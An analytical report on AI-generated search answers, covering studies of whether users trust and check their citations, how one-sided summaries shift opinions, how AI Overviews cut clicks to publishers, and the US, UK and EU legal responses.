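The result for other users' ratings averages the effects of high and low ratings. Li and Aral made up the percentage of users who had found an answer helpful, showing participants high percentages on some answers (65% to 95%) and low ones on others (5% to 35%). Trust was 0.21 points lower with the low percentages.

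Green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. Answers with only orange marks scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colors. That reaction is sensible, because the researchers had put orange on claims that other sources contradicted. No group saw green marks alone, so the experiment can't establish the paper's further conclusion that showing high confidence lowers trust.

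In some answers, Li and Aral replaced one reference with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Participants trusted these answers only 0.02 points less than answers with valid links, a difference indistinguishable from zero. They spent about six seconds longer on each question when it had references, and longest on the first question they saw, but the researchers found no sign that they noticed the bad links. The other links in these answers still worked, so the result doesn't show that people would accept an answer in which every link was false.

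The researchers left two of the nine answers out of the comparison between valid and bad links because those answers were wrong before the researchers changed anything. The answer about vaccines recommended a regular booster for a much narrower age range than the page it cited. Google's system answered a question about government policies to fight inflation by recommending higher public spending and lower tax rates, and it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Those policies fight falling prices and would tend to make inflation worse. The inflation question was one of only three on which reference links clearly raised trust, even though the cited article's title could have exposed the mistake.

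These effects are small. A rise of 0.09 on a seven-point scale would be hard to notice in any one person. The main analysis also treats each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine different people, which makes chance differences look more reliable. When Li and Aral ran a stricter test that reshuffled people between groups, the effect of references on trust remained statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the difference in trust between AI answers and ordinary search did not (p = 0.27). The paper's claim that people trust AI search less is therefore weaker than its claim about links.

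In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Some saw no citations, some saw one, and others saw five. The citations were either the top Google results for the answer or taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Average trust was 7.7 out of 10 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation.

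The paper reports that even random citations raised trust, but its figures support this only weakly. Valid citations raised trust by about 0.39 points. Random ones raised it by 0.27 less, or about 0.13, which could easily be chance in a sample this size. It is safer to conclude that random citations earned less trust than valid ones, so at least some people noticed the difference.

Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%, where checking meant only holding the mouse over a citation to see the web address. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues suggest that people check because they already doubt the answer, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. Checking could also have reduced their trust, but the experiment did not randomly assign anyone to check, so it doesn't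 show whether this happened. People who had checked a random citation gave no lower ratings to the answers that followed, so discovering one irrelevant source did little to make them warier.

### Learning and opinion

Skipping the sources may also affect what people learn. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared learning from AI summaries and from ordinary web search in seven experiments with 10,462 people. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) concludes that people who learn from summaries risk gaining shallower knowledge, even when the core facts are the same. The paper's explanation is that people who search have to find and combine the sources themselves.

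Some of this evidence is participants' own reports of how much they learned, which may be unreliable. A blind test described in infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) is more convincing. Participants learned about a topic and then wrote advice on it, and 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing how the writers had done their research. The raters found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

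In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad explains that people who received a summary with web links were still not motivated to open the sources. Melumad does not object to using AI for quick facts, but is concerned about its use for subjects that people need to understand well enough to act on.

A one-sided summary can shift readers' opinions even when results on the same page present the other side. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults mock results pages about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Some pages also had a summary of those results that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms.

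Summaries that stressed benefits raised attitudes toward the product or practice by 0.38 points on a six-point scale, and summaries that stressed harms lowered them by 0.40. The summaries contained only information already in the results, and people spent about as long on the page with or without one. Only the harm summaries had a clear effect on what people intended to do and which policies they supported. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle.

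Participants in this experiment could find the missing side in the headlines and extracts of the results without clicking anything. But the links did not work, the site names were fictitious, and participants were given a page instead of searching for something they wanted to know. Xu, Dash and colleagues also made the summaries one-sided on purpose, so the result shows what a slanted summary can do but not how often real ones are slanted.

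### When is checking worth the effort?

It is worth checking an answer when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the effort of checking.

Suppose a check takes two minutes and the reader values their time at $15 an hour, so each check costs 50 cents. If 5% of answers are wrong, checking is worthwhile when an error would cost more than $10. The table applies this calculation to three questions, with invented figures for the harm. The last column repeats it for a reader who believes only 1% of answers are wrong.

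| Question | Harm if the answer is wrong | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did this film come out? | $0.10 | Half a cent: don't check | A tenth of a cent: don't check |
| How long after using this herbicide can I sow grass? | $40 of wasted seed | $2: check | $0.40: don't check |
| Is my liver test result normal? | $10,000 | $500: check | $100: check |

Readers who underestimate how often answers are wrong may skip checks worth making. In the herbicide question, a reader who believes the error rate is 1% when it is actually 5% will skip a check worth four times its cost.

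Readers who don't check answers can easily overestimate an engine's accuracy, because they learn of a mistake only when something visibly goes wrong. If that happens with one error in five, an engine that is wrong 5% of the time will seem to be wrong 1% of the time, and a reader will have about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of noticing no errors in 50 answers. Even a reader who checks 20 answers has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finding nothing wrong. Each answer that causes no trouble makes checking the next one seem less worthwhile, and a reader who stops checking no longer sees most of the evidence that could change their mind.

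Some people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues said they had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the results. Others did not check because they used AI to save time and checking was "an extra step". Ding and colleagues expected checking to decline over their ten questions and found that it did not, but a session with a median length of 17 minutes is probably too short for a habit of not checking to form.

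A more accurate engine can leave readers believing more errors if they check its answers less often. Suppose an engine gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and readers check half of the answers and catch every error in the ones they check. They believe five wrong answers. If the engine improves to six errors in 100 and readers stop checking, they believe six. They have also saved 50 checks, which may leave them better off if the questions were trivial, but they are worse off if the extra error was about a medicine.

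The calculation so far assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only half of them, the harm has to be twice as large before checking is worth the effort. Poor citations raise that threshold further. Amani and colleagues found that the citation directly after a claim supported it less than half the time, so a reader who opens that link will often have to try another.

A bigger difficulty is that readers have to guess how likely an error is, and how much harm it could do, before they check. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a survey about verifying chatbot answers, 38.9% of respondents said that high stakes prompted them to double-check. About 11% of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Neither habit would reliably catch the AI Overview that gave liver test ranges for men without saying they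 were for men. The numbers looked like ordinary reference figures, and a woman whose result fell within them would have concluded that nothing was at stake.

### Did users of ranked results check?

Defenders of answer engines can argue that not clicking is often reasonable and that people didn't verify ranked results either, and much of this is right. By the calculation above, nobody should spend two minutes confirming a film's release year. In the Pew Research Center data, about two-thirds of all searches, with or without an AI Overview, ended with the person going elsewhere on Google or leaving without clicking a result. Relying on whatever Google puts first also predates AI Overviews. Allawati and colleagues found that people still look most at the top left of the page, as they did before.

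The click rates of 1% and 15% don't measure a fall in verification. People who open a link on a page of ranked results mostly do so to get the answer. To verify it, they would have to open a second page and compare the two. A fair comparison would be between the share of searchers who open a second page and the share of AI Overview readers who open any source, but none of these studies measured both.

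The clearer change is that people see less of a source without trying. Someone who opened a gardening advice page to find out when to sow grass would usually also see who published it, and perhaps its date and the region it covered. They could notice that the advice was for a different climate without intending to check anything. A reader of the generated answer gets the sowing date immediately but has to make a separate effort to see the rest. The loss is smaller for simple facts, because featured snippets and knowledge panels had already been supplying those without a click for years.

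Even when each reader is right not to check an answer, the losses from errors add up. Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost each reader $1. The expected loss to one reader is 5 cents, so a 50-cent check isn't worth it. If 1,000 people read the same answer, their combined expected loss is $50, and a single check on behalf of all of them would be worth it. No individual reader has a reason to make that check, but the company that publishes the answer could. It would have to check more than once, because AI Overviews vary from one run to the next.

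## What happens to traffic at the sites that supply the answers?

For about two decades, web search depended on an exchange in which websites let Google copy their pages into an index and show short extracts, and Google sent them visitors. A site could block Google's crawler, but it would then disappear from the results. As Agarwal and Sen point out, each visit could bring in advertising money or a new subscriber, or introduce someone who would later return without going through Google.

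The exchange worked because an extract seldom replaced the page. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, review earlier research on services such as Google News and conclude that lists of headlines and links mostly brought publishers more readers. When Google News shut down in Spain in December 2014, news reading there fell by roughly 20%, according to a study cited by Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*. A generated answer could also send visitors to the sources it links to, but it gives readers less reason to click.

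### Hiding AI Overviews at random

Agarwal and Sen avoided the main weakness of the Pew data by deciding at random who saw AI Overviews. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States, who installed a Chrome extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. Google looked as usual for 396 participants. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode. The extension also recorded when Google had produced an AI Overview, even if it was then removed, so the researchers could compare how the first two groups behaved on searches that produced one.

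The first two rows of the table use figures from the paper's June revision, as reported by PPC Land, and the rest come from the April draft.

| Searches that triggered an AI Overview | Shown | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites, per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no click to an outside site | 73% | 54% |
| Clicks on other Google features, per search | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Clicks on ads, per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |

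The first row leaves out ads but includes clicks on the AI Overview's own citations, which made up about 8% of all clicks in the data.

People quote the main result either as the fall in clicks caused by showing AI Overviews or as the rise caused by hiding them, and the two percentages differ because they have different baselines. In the April draft, clicks averaged 0.38 with AI Overviews and 0.61 without. The gap of 0.23 is a 38% fall from 0.61 or a 60% rise from 0.38. The June revision gives a fall of 39.8%, equivalent to a rise of about 66%. Agarwal and Sen also report that hiding an AI Overview at the top of the page raised clicks by 88%, equivalent to a fall of 47% when it is shown.

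When Google produced no AI Overview, the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate (0.63 and 0.66), as expected if the extension changed nothing else. Including these unaffected searches makes the overall loss smaller. Across all searches in the April draft, people made 0.52 clicks per search with AI Overviews and 0.64 without them, a fall of about 19%. The loss will grow if AI Overviews appear on more searches. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, reports that Similarweb found them on 43% of US searches in mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier.

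Most of the lost clicks would have gone to prominent results. With the AI Overview at the top, the first ranked result received 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23. When the Overview appeared lower on the page, clicks didn't change, but Google chose the position, so those searches may have involved different kinds of questions. Clicks clearly fell for people seeking information but not for those looking for a particular site or something to buy, though the study had far fewer of those searches.

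Users seemed not to miss the summaries. More than 95% of participants either noticed no change in their search pages or weren't sure. Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google at about 4.0 out of 5, and gave nearly identical scores for the quality of information and the ease of finding it. These ratings are good evidence that AI Overviews didn't make people noticeably happier with search over two weeks, but weaker evidence that they have no value, because someone can save half a minute on a question without changing their general opinion of Google.

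The AI Mode results are less reliable because many people in that group removed the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed probably liked AI Mode more than average. Even so, they rated their satisfaction more than a point lower than the group with ordinary Google did. They made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for ordinary Google. The true gap may be wider, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, however many questions it contained.

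The experiment covered only desktop computers, and the effect might be larger on a phone's smaller screen. Liu reports that a second randomized experiment, by Wang and colleagues, also found a fall of about 40%.

### Wikipedia, Reddit and ChatGPT

In an October revision of their February 2026 paper, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated that AI Overviews had cut traffic to English Wikipedia by about 5%. Their original estimate was about 15%, which other papers still cite.

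Both versions compare English articles with the same articles in other languages. For example, if English visits fell by 8% while visits in the other language fell by 3%, the estimated effect of AI Overviews would be a drop of about 5%. The February version used all page views and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. The revision uses only visits from search engines and compares English separately with German and French, using roughly half a million articles for each comparison. English search visits fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French.

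The two close figures are reassuring, but the estimate still depends heavily on the comparison language. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's comparison with Japanese, kept as a check, gives a fall of 16.5%, though it covers a shorter period and a very different readership. The method also assumes that English readership would otherwise have kept pace with German and French. In the researchers' tests of this assumption, the estimate stays clearly below zero only if any drift after the launch is no more than about 40% of the largest shift seen before it for German, or 35% for French. The direction of the effect is probably right, but its size is uncertain.

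A 5% fall at Wikipedia is compatible with a 40% fall in the experiment, because most visits to English Wikipedia didn't follow a search with an AI Overview. Suppose 40% of its search visits come from the United States, and 30% of those visits follow a search with an AI Overview. A 40% drop in the affected visits would then reduce Wikipedia's total search visits by 4.8% (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4). Both shares are invented for illustration.

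English Wikipedia loses about 100 million search visits a month, by the revised estimate. Wikipedia carries no ads, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a thousand page views are worth $9 to $31 to a site that does. The same loss would cost such a site $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month.

On Reddit, by contrast, AI Overviews seem to have increased activity. Google bars sexually explicit communities from AI Overviews but includes them in ordinary results, so Zhang and colleagues used them as a comparison group. After AI Overviews expanded to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12.0% relative to the explicit ones. The gain was 2.3 times as large in communities built on opinions and experience as in those built on facts. The researchers suggest that a summary can replace a fact but not a discussion, so it draws readers to the discussion.

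Activity in the two kinds of community could have diverged for unrelated reasons, and American users already had AI Overviews for three months of the "before" period. Comment counts also don't measure visits, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect on new posts. After Google launched AI Mode, the extra gain for experience-based communities disappeared for comments and shrank by 59% for the number of people commenting. People can ask AI Mode follow-up questions that they might once have taken to Reddit.

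Chatbots send even fewer visitors to other sites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) studied US desktop browsing while OpenAI was rolling out ChatGPT's search feature. Users visited another site during 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1% of Google queries. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain several questions and many sessions, such as those asking for help with an email, involve no search. Sites that rely on advertising received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, while reference and technical sites received a larger share.

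### What publishers report

Publishers' own figures measure the losses more directly but are weaker evidence of their cause. Digital Content Next, an American trade association, asked its members about visits from Google in May and June 2025, and 19 of about 40 companies replied. The median change from a year earlier was a 10% fall (7% for news brands and 14% for the rest). The 25% in the headline of Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* is the largest fall in the range that covered most members.

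The association's chief executive blamed AI Overviews directly and called the numbers "damning" in Kint (2025), *Facts*. But the companies that replied may have been those with the most to complain about. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, so they were already appearing during the earlier weeks in the comparison. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the launch itself.

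A British association of magazine publishers gave the country's competition regulator a more specific example, a member's page about getting rid of an insect. The page stayed on the first page of Google's results, but over a year the share of searchers who clicked on it fell from 5.1% to 0.6%. A generated answer is a very plausible reason for the drop, since the question has a short practical answer, but the association presumably didn't pick a typical page.

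Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, has much broader data. Over two years, visits from search engines fell by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium ones and 22% for large ones, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% in the year to November 2025, according to Chartbeat data in the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. The starting month included a US presidential election, which would have made the decline look worse for American sites.

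A site's readership doesn't always fall as much as its search traffic. Search Engine Land notes that total weekly page views at Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, as more people arrived directly or through messaging apps. ChatGPT supplied less than 1% of traffic even after its referrals tripled. A large, well-known newspaper can partly make up for lost Google traffic with direct visits and messaging apps, but a small gardening site that people know only from search results probably can't.

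Some individual companies have described worse losses. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that *Business Insider* cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55%. That fall is measured from April 2022, two years before AI Overviews reached the public, so AI Overviews can't have caused all of it. Vox Media blamed the "decimation of search traffic" when it began selling parts of its business in May 2026. Executives know their companies' accounts, but they also have reason to blame Google rather than their own decisions.

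Forecasts are even weaker evidence. Reeves (2026) reports in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* that the AOP, a British association of online publishers, expects Google traffic to eight leading publishers to halve by the third quarter of 2027. The AOP represents publishers, and a projection from eight of them is a poor guide to the rest.

The most widely repeated numbers come from search-marketing firms and vary with the method. PPC Land lists two estimates from Ahrefs for the loss of clicks at top-ranked pages, 34.5% in April 2025 and 58% in February 2026. Seer Interactive found that click rates on searches with AI Overviews fell by 61% for ordinary results and 68% for ads between June 2024 and September 2025. But Agarwal and Sen detected no change in ad clicks when they varied only the AI Overview, so something else may have been reducing clicks at Seer's clients.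 By contrast, Semrush data reported in AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic* show that, for keywords with AI Overviews, the share of searches ending without a click fell from more than 45% to 38% during 2025. Google may have added AI Overviews to searches on which people click more.

### Google's reply

In its defense, Google claims that AI Overviews send sites "higher-quality clicks", from people who stay longer and are more likely to buy, and that the total number of clicks has been stable. Reid, Google's head of search, wrote that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic", and Fox said that "from our point of view the web is thriving".

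Agarwal and Sen tested the quality claim in their June revision. They measured how often people used the back button to return to Google, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything else, and how long they spent on the page. None of these differed meaningfully between people who saw AI Overviews and people who didn't.

In the experiment, AI Overviews seem to have removed good and bad visits alike. If they had mainly removed worthless visits, the share of visits that end quickly should have clearly fallen. Suppose 30 of every 100 visits end within ten seconds. If AI Overviews removed those 30 and ten others, none of the remaining 60 would end quickly. If they removed both kinds in the same proportion, 18 of the 60 would still end quickly, the same 30% as before. The experiment didn't measure purchases or subscriptions, though, so Google could still be right that the remaining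 visitors buy more.

The claim about volume is harder to test. Clicks per search can fall by 19% while total clicks stay level, if people search about 23% more. Agarwal and Sen found no significant change in the number of searches, but their estimate is imprecise. People with AI Overviews made an average of 98 searches in two weeks, and, within the margin of error, hiding the overviews could have reduced that number by as many as 22 or increased it by as many as 12. Total clicks per person are more informative because they include any change in how often people search. On searches that triggered an AI Overview, each person made about 16 outside clicks in two weeks when it was shown and 23.5 when it was hidden.

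But a two-week experiment is too short to rule out Google's argument entirely. Over many months, AI Overviews may have led people to ask Google questions they would once have asked a friend or a chatbot. Removing the summaries without telling anyone wouldn't undo that habit, so the experiment wouldn't measure the extra searches.

Google's claim also covers every site on the web, and clicks lost by newspapers may have gone to shops or forums. For news publishers alone, more recent evidence does not support the claim. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* reported that 565 American and British news sites got a stable share of their traffic from Google, but those older Chartbeat data combined search with Discover, a feed of recommended articles. Later figures separate the two and show that traffic from both fell.

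Google could answer most of these questions itself. Agarwal and Sen said in an interview, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that the company must have run the same kind of experiment internally on millions of users.

### Will there be less to cite?

The larger worry is that lost visits will leave answer engines with less to draw on. Aral and colleagues argue that publishers who lose traffic have less incentive to report or create new information. Xu and colleagues note that most digital publishers depend on advertising, so each lost visit reduces their revenue. The engine benefits from a page whether or not anyone opens it, so the site bears the loss from a missed visit.

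Suppose a gardening article costs $300 to research and write, and Google would send it 20,000 visitors over its lifetime, worth $20 per thousand. The article would earn $400, so it would be worth publishing. With 40% fewer visitors, it would earn $240, and the site would lose money by publishing it. People asking about their lawns would find the information just as useful, but many would read it in an AI Overview, and the site would no longer recover the cost of writing it. Articles that earn far more than they cost would still be worth writing after the same fall in traffic.

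Unpaid volunteers can respond similarly. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research suggesting that Wikipedia's contributors write more when they have more readers. Their own study doesn't test whether the lost visits reduced editing.

There is much less evidence for this last step than for the fall in clicks. The clearest decline in supply is at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. New questions fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to a study cited by Zhang and colleagues. But programmers had begun asking the chatbot instead of each other, which is different from a publisher cutting back because search sends it fewer readers.

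Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found no cuts at newspapers. Editorial jobs made up a growing share of publishers' job advertisements after ChatGPT appeared. Publishers didn't produce more text, but they added more images and interactive features, which are harder for a chatbot to reproduce. However, the main analysis stops in May 2024 to exclude the effects of AI Overviews, so it covers only the period before the largest known loss of search traffic.

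Few sites have deliberately withdrawn from AI Overviews, although since 31 August 2026 any website has been able to leave without a stated penalty in ordinary search. Liu found that more than 99.5% of sites that already blocked AI crawlers were still cited a week later, with no sign of many leaving by mid-November. A site may reasonably prefer a few clicks from citations to none. Liu's method would not detect a site that stayed in AI Overviews but stopped commissioning new articles.

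Some of the pages that lose visits won't be missed. Hundreds of sites explain when to sow grass, and many of them copy one another or bury the date under ads and a long introduction. If a third of them closed, readers and answer engines would lose almost nothing. More generally, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that a fall in traffic doesn't prove people are worse off, because they may be getting the same information faster.

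That argument works best for pages that repeat widely available facts. It is less convincing as a description of all the clicks lost in the experiment, since these came largely from the top results and the visits were no shorter than the rest. Pages that add little can also fund pages that add a lot. A local newspaper, for example, might use the ad money from its recipes and television listings to pay a court reporter. If AI Overviews replace the recipes, the newspaper could lose money for court reporting that AI Overviews can't do. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to track what sites publish on each subject as AI Overviews spread, and none of these studies has done that.

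## What can publishers require of an answer engine?

Suppose a gardening magazine tells readers to wait six weeks after using a certain herbicide before sowing grass, and an answer engine draws on the article. The magazine might want to keep the article out of the answer (consent), to have its name and a link beside the advice (credit), or to be paid for the article's use (payment). It might also want to stop the engine from misreporting the six weeks as six days (accurate representation). A publisher can get one of these without the others. The Tow Center, for example, found that licensing deals did not guarantee publishers accurate credit.

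| Demand | Main legal routes | How far they go |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Competition rules, copyright | The UK obliges Google to offer an opt-out. With other engines, sites rely largely on instructions to crawlers, which a crawler can ignore. |
| Credit | Competition rules | In the UK, Google has to take reasonable steps to credit sources accurately. |
| Payment | Copyright, competition law | Publishers have obtained money mainly through private deals. |
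| Accurate representation | Trademark law, and defamation law for damaging falsehoods | Trademark law may help when an engine puts invented text under a publisher's name. |

### Why the American antitrust suits failed

Chegg, an education technology company, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, *Billboard* and *Variety*, sued Google in 2025. They argued that Google used its dominance in search to make publishers supply material for AI Overviews, because a publisher that refused risked losing its place in the search results. They also argued that in a competitive market Google would have to pay for republishing their work. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both suits on 30 September 2026, as Rao (2026) reports in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*

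A central part of the publishers' case was that search is a trade in which sites supply content and Google supplies visitors. Judge Mehta found that they had described only a hope of receiving visitors. "But an expectation is not an agreement," he wrote, adding that this was simply how a general search engine works.

Mehta had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, so he did not doubt the company's power. The dismissal also left open whether AI Overviews take visitors from publishers. At this stage a US court asks whether a claim could succeed if the alleged facts were true, so better traffic data would not have helped. The fall of about 40% in clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured is not evidence that Google ever promised those clicks.

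Mehta expressed some sympathy for publishers but thought Congress or regulators were better suited to address the problem. Similar suits by two newspaper companies, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, had failed in March. The publishers can appeal, and the ruling does not decide whether Google infringed their copyright (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*).

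### What the UK requires of Google

British publishers got some of what the American ones wanted without having to prove that Google broke the law. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, gave Google "strategic market status" in general search. This status is for companies with substantial and entrenched market power, and it lets the CMA impose rules on their conduct. The CMA first used this power on 3 June 2026. The binding text is its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, and the *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* explain what the CMA expects in practice.

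| Duty | What Google has to do |
|---|---|
| Opting out | Let publishers withhold content from both training and grounding, in search features and in other products such as Gemini. |
| No workarounds | Not get withheld content by another route, such as paying a third party to crawl the site. |
| Information | Explain how it uses publishers' content and what each control covers. |
| Engagement data | Tell each publisher how often its content appeared in generated answers, how many people clicked, and what share that was. |
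| Attribution | Take reasonable steps to credit content clearly and accurately, and give users a clear way to reach it. |
| No retaliation | Not rank a site lower in ordinary results, or remove its extracts, because it opted out. |

These duties took effect on 3 December 2026, except that Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from its search answers. They last until October 2030 unless the CMA changes them. They cover answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based, so an American gardening magazine can withhold its articles from answers shown in Leeds. They don't cover Perplexity or ChatGPT. Google objected that the rules could restrict it more than its close rivals.

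"Publisher" here means anyone who puts content on the web, including a charity or a hobbyist with a blog. But their content is still included by default. Several respondents asked the CMA to make Google get permission first, saying they had allowed crawling only so that Google could list and link to their pages. The CMA replied in its full decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), that its rule is independent of copyright policy, which the government is still working on.

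The requirement does not oblige Google to pay anyone. The CMA expects publishers to have a stronger position in negotiations because they will have the right to refuse. It promises to monitor whether they can get fair payment, and to bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value" if needed. Some respondents wanted that work to start sooner because they doubted publishers could afford to leave AI Overviews.

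The CMA weakened its original proposal on accuracy. Its draft guidance expected Google to publish measures of how factual its generated answers are, but Google objected that this would reveal sensitive information to competitors. The CMA agreed that publishing these figures for Google alone could put the company at a disadvantage, since users couldn't compare them with figures for other services. It also said it had no evidence that Google was less factual than comparable services. That is a reasonable argument about competition, but it doesn't show that Google's answers are accurate, because all of these services could be inaccurate. Google must still describe the steps it takes to ensure and measure factuality.

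The duty to attribute content accurately may partly fill this gap. If an AI Overview cites the magazine for a six-day wait, the magazine could argue that the attribution is inaccurate even though the name and link are correct. But Google only has to take reasonable steps, so a single mistake would not necessarily be a breach.

The CMA also rejected a formal complaints process for wrong attributions, because Google might have to handle complaints from a significant share of the several billion websites in its index. It pointed to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on AI Overviews, but acknowledged that publishers can't see the data these collect. A publisher that is still unhappy can withdraw the affected page, but Google can still generate the same answer from other pages or from what the model learned in training.

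Another gap concerns pages that shape an answer without appearing in it. The draft guidance referred to crediting content that made a "significant contribution" to a response. Google argued that such content is inherently difficult to identify and that it might have to list dozens of irrelevant sources. The CMA dropped the phrase as ambiguous and technically challenging, so the requirement has no clear test for which pages behind an answer deserve credit.

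Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for ordinary search and for AI, as one trade association said Microsoft and OpenAI already do. A site could then block the AI crawler directly instead of relying on Google to respect a setting. The CMA judged separate crawlers about as effective as a setting, but more expensive. It argued that someone would have to monitor Google's systems in either case, because Google could still pass pages internally from the search index to an AI model. This is correct, though separate crawlers would have let publishers see how often Google collects their pages for each purpose.

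### What a site gives up by opting out

Google announced its own opt-out on the day the CMA imposed the requirement, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reported on 1 September that the opt-out was available worldwide. It is a setting in Search Console, Google's free service for website owners. According to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*, a change generally takes effect within one or two days. The setting applies to everything under the web address an owner registered, but the owner can register a section of the site separately and give it a different setting.

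A site that opts out disappears from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the generated parts of Discover. It loses any visits from their links, and Google stops using its pages to ground those answers. Google doesn't use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. The setting doesn't cover training, so an owner who wants to opt out of that also has to block Google-Extended. Google acknowledges in its documentation that it can still write a similar answer using other sites.

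News sites may lose more by opting out. Search Engine Journal's *What opting out of Google's AI search features means now* describes data from NewzDash, which sells tracking tools to publishers, showing Google's "Top Stories" headlines inside some AI Overviews in the United States. A site that opts out might therefore lose its place among those headlines. The UK ban on retaliation may not protect that placement, because the ban covers only the parts of the results page outside the generated features. Its coverage shrinks as Google turns more of the page into generated text.

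To decide whether to stay, a publisher needs to know how many visits the generated answers send it. Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)* shows impressions, or how often links to the site appeared. Impressions alone are not much help, because 100,000 of them could bring 100 visits or 5,000. Google has had to report clicks for UK users since 3 December (Dobler, 2026, *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*). The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) allows Google to combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a publisher can't tell which of them sends more visitors.

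Even with complete data, a single site may have little to gain from leaving an AI Overview. Suppose ten gardening sites rank for the same question and an AI Overview cites all of them. Suppose also that each site would get 100 visits a day without the AI Overview but gets 60 with it, 55 from the ranked results and 5 from the citations.

| What the sites do | Daily visits to the magazine | Daily visits to each other site |
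|---|---|---|
| Nobody opts out | 60 | 60 |
| Only the magazine opts out | 55 | about 60 |
| All ten opt out, and the AI Overview disappears | 100 | 100 |

If only the magazine opts out, it loses five visits, because Google can write nearly the same answer from the other nine sites. All ten would be better off if they opted out together, but one remaining site could be enough to sustain the AI Overview, and an agreement between competitors to opt out might break competition law. The opt-out gives more bargaining power to a publisher with exclusive material, such as an investigative newspaper, than to a site that repeats common advice about lawns, because Google would have to pay for the exclusive material or do without it.

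### The European investigation

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of Google on 9 December 2025 (case AT.40983). According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025), the Commission is concerned that Google may have used publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without compensating them appropriately or letting them refuse. The investigation also covers Google's use of YouTube videos for AI.

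In the EU case, publishers can argue that Google's terms are unfair without showing that Google ever promised them traffic in a contract. EUbusiness' *EU probe into Google use of online content for AI purposes* explains that Google's practices may break rules against abusing a dominant position, which can include imposing unfair terms. When the investigation opened, Tim Cowen, a lawyer advising two of the groups that criticized Google, said the company had "broken the bargain that underpins the internet", DW reported. Mehta later found that much the same bargain was only an expectation.

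The European Publishers Council, an association of media companies, filed its own complaint in February 2026. In July the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire, due by 28 August, that asked whether they planned to use the opt-out and what would influence their decision. It also asked about Google's plan to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode. The answers could determine the outcome of the case, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

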